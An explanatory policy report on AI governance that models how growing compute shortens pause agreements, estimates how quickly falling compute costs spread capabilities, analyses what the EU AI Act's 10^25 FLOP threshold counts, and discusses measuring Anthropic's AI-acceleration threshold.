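*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a three-year pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research, while their stock of compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up. More compute lets the follower catch up faster, so the leader has less time to respond even though neither country's AI has visibly improved.

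Gan divides the follower's progress into its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. Spreading slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the result is

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the ratio of copied progress to own progress when the leader stops. If four-fifths of the follower's progress is copied, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts twelve months. If nothing is copied, the same lead lasts only six months.

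In the full model, which allows research to speed up, the agreement can hold only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. If catching up takes less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost the countries more than they gain from cooperating. In the table, the lead stays at six months and only the source of the follower's progress changes.

| Share of the follower's initial progress that is copied | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after two years | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
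|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (main example) | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never |

The 81% is calculated rather than measured. It follows from values Gan chose to reproduce a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With the same catch-up time, the simpler formula gives a share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

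The division also affects which policy works best. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. This favours protecting trade secrets over restricting chips, but only if copying is the follower's main source of progress.

Gan's conclusion that growing compute shortens the time to respond is much more reliable than the specific dates. The dates depend on invented values for what each country gains or loses, and halving the assumed cost of monitoring moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 31.8. Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, but in the main example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The conclusion about compute depends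 on neither assumption, and it is a good reason for an agreement to limit compute as well as capabilities.

### How soon smaller developers can catch up

A dangerous capability may at first be available only to a company that can afford an enormous training run. How long this lasts depends on the rate of software progress. The next table shows how long it takes for the required training compute to fall 100-fold. The last column adds the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year.

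| Software progress per year | Years until compute needed falls 100-fold | Years until cost falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 6.9 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A government with eleven years to prepare could wait for better evidence or build defences slowly, but with one year it would have to start before the capability appeared. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher forecasts 20-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. If such rates continued, a 100-fold fall would take about a year and a half, with a range from ten months to 6.6 years, which covers much of the span from one to eleven years.

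The highest rates apply only to some developers, because they include savings from distillation. Suppose that a 16-fold annual saving combines a 4-fold gain from better methods with a 4-fold gain from better teacher models. A developer with access to the latest models would need 100 times less compute after 1.7 years. A developer without access would gain only from better methods, so the same reduction would take 3.3 years.

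A forecast of how dangerous capabilities spread needs a separate category for access to a stronger model. A company can restrict access by refusing dangerous questions or blocking users who collect answers on a large scale, although neither measure is likely to stop everyone. If the company publishes the model's parameters, or someone steals them, others can run the model without paying to train one.

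The slow rates can also mislead. A 3-fold estimate based on pretraining excludes savings from later stages of training, and dangerous skills may improve faster or slower than average scores. For example, a capability that depends on private laboratory data may stay expensive while general models become cheap.

### What the EU threshold counts

Lawmakers use training compute because developers can estimate it before they release a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft or attack. The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, but people can disagree about what belongs in the total.

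The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the word. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release, but the guidelines make several exceptions:

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
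| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during training | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments on synthetic data | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |

The exceptions can put equally capable models on different sides of the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data for it. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold. If the company publishes the synthetic data, only the 8 × 10^24 counts, and the presumption no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

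Distillation leaves a larger gap. Training a student model might take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating its teacher's answers might take another 10^24. The student would stay below the threshold even if training the teacher had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it might perform almost as well as the teacher on many tasks. There is a practical case for not counting the teacher's training compute, since one teacher can have many students, but leaving it out makes the threshold a poor measure of what a distilled model can do.

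The definition also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, so a reasoning model's training compute is the same whether it works on a problem for an hour or answers immediately. The guidelines count all arithmetic operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer who switches to faster 8-bit arithmetic may reach the threshold sooner without spending more.

The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, on other grounds such as its capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

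According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a separate test applies to companies that modify someone else's model: they become providers themselves only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, further training with 9 × 10^24 would fall below that limit. The limit spares companies that make small adjustments from being treated as providers, but a modification that uses little compute can still add important skills.

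### Raising or lowering a legal threshold

Software progress changes which models a fixed compute threshold covers. If software improves 3-fold a year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. At 10-fold a year, it would need only 10^22, which is below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A regulator who wants to cover every model above a certain level of capability would have to keep lowering the threshold.

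A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the compute of leading models grows 4-fold a year, a threshold that grew at the same rate would reach 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in three years. The study also warns that pretraining compute has become a weaker guide to capability, because developers now gain more from synthetic data and from reasoning when the model is used.

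The two aims require changes in opposite directions, so better estimates of software progress can't settle which way to move the threshold. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or delay these providers' duties.

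American states have drawn the boundary differently. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but does not mention synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by legislators in June 2025 and before later amendments, explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That rule would have covered some of the student models that the EU's count leaves out.

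### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. This is harder to measure because it requires dividing the credit for progress among AI, people and compute. In a survey in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a four-fold gain in productivity, which shows how much this division matters.

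The next table shows how much faster research would go if the survey were right, experimental compute stayed fixed and progress were proportional to research effort.

| Labour's share of research costs | Speed if the elasticity of substitution is 1 | Speed if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| One half | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |

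So the same survey result can put Anthropic above or below its threshold, depending on two numbers that outsiders don't know. The survey figure is also probably too high.

Anthropic could instead start from measured progress and subtract what compute and people contributed. Suppose the ECI had been rising by 14 points a year and now rises by 28. If training compute went from growing 4-fold a year to 12-fold at the same time, the extra compute would explain about 7 of the 14 additional points, at 6.5 points per log unit. AI could then account for at most a 1.5-fold acceleration. Someone who ignored the change in compute would wrongly conclude that AI had doubled the pace.

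Subtracting compute can also hide AI's contribution. If agents rewrite the training software and raise chip utilisation from 30% to 60%, the same chips perform twice as many operations. Counting that gain as compute avoids double counting in a forecast of effective compute, but here it would leave the gain out of AI's contribution. The same happens when a model writes better training examples and the company attributes the improvement to data. For this threshold, AI's contribution has to include its work on any input.

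Dividing credit between people and AI causes a similar problem. If people propose all of a team's ideas and agents run all of its experiments, a list of who invented what would give people all the credit, even if the team would progress half as fast without its agents. Anthropic could make the opposite error and give agents too much credit if it took them away from a team for a few days, because people who have come to rely on agents may work more slowly without them than they did before agents existed. A trial lasting several months, with compute held equal and teams assigned at random, would give people time to adjust and show whether the acceleration lasts.
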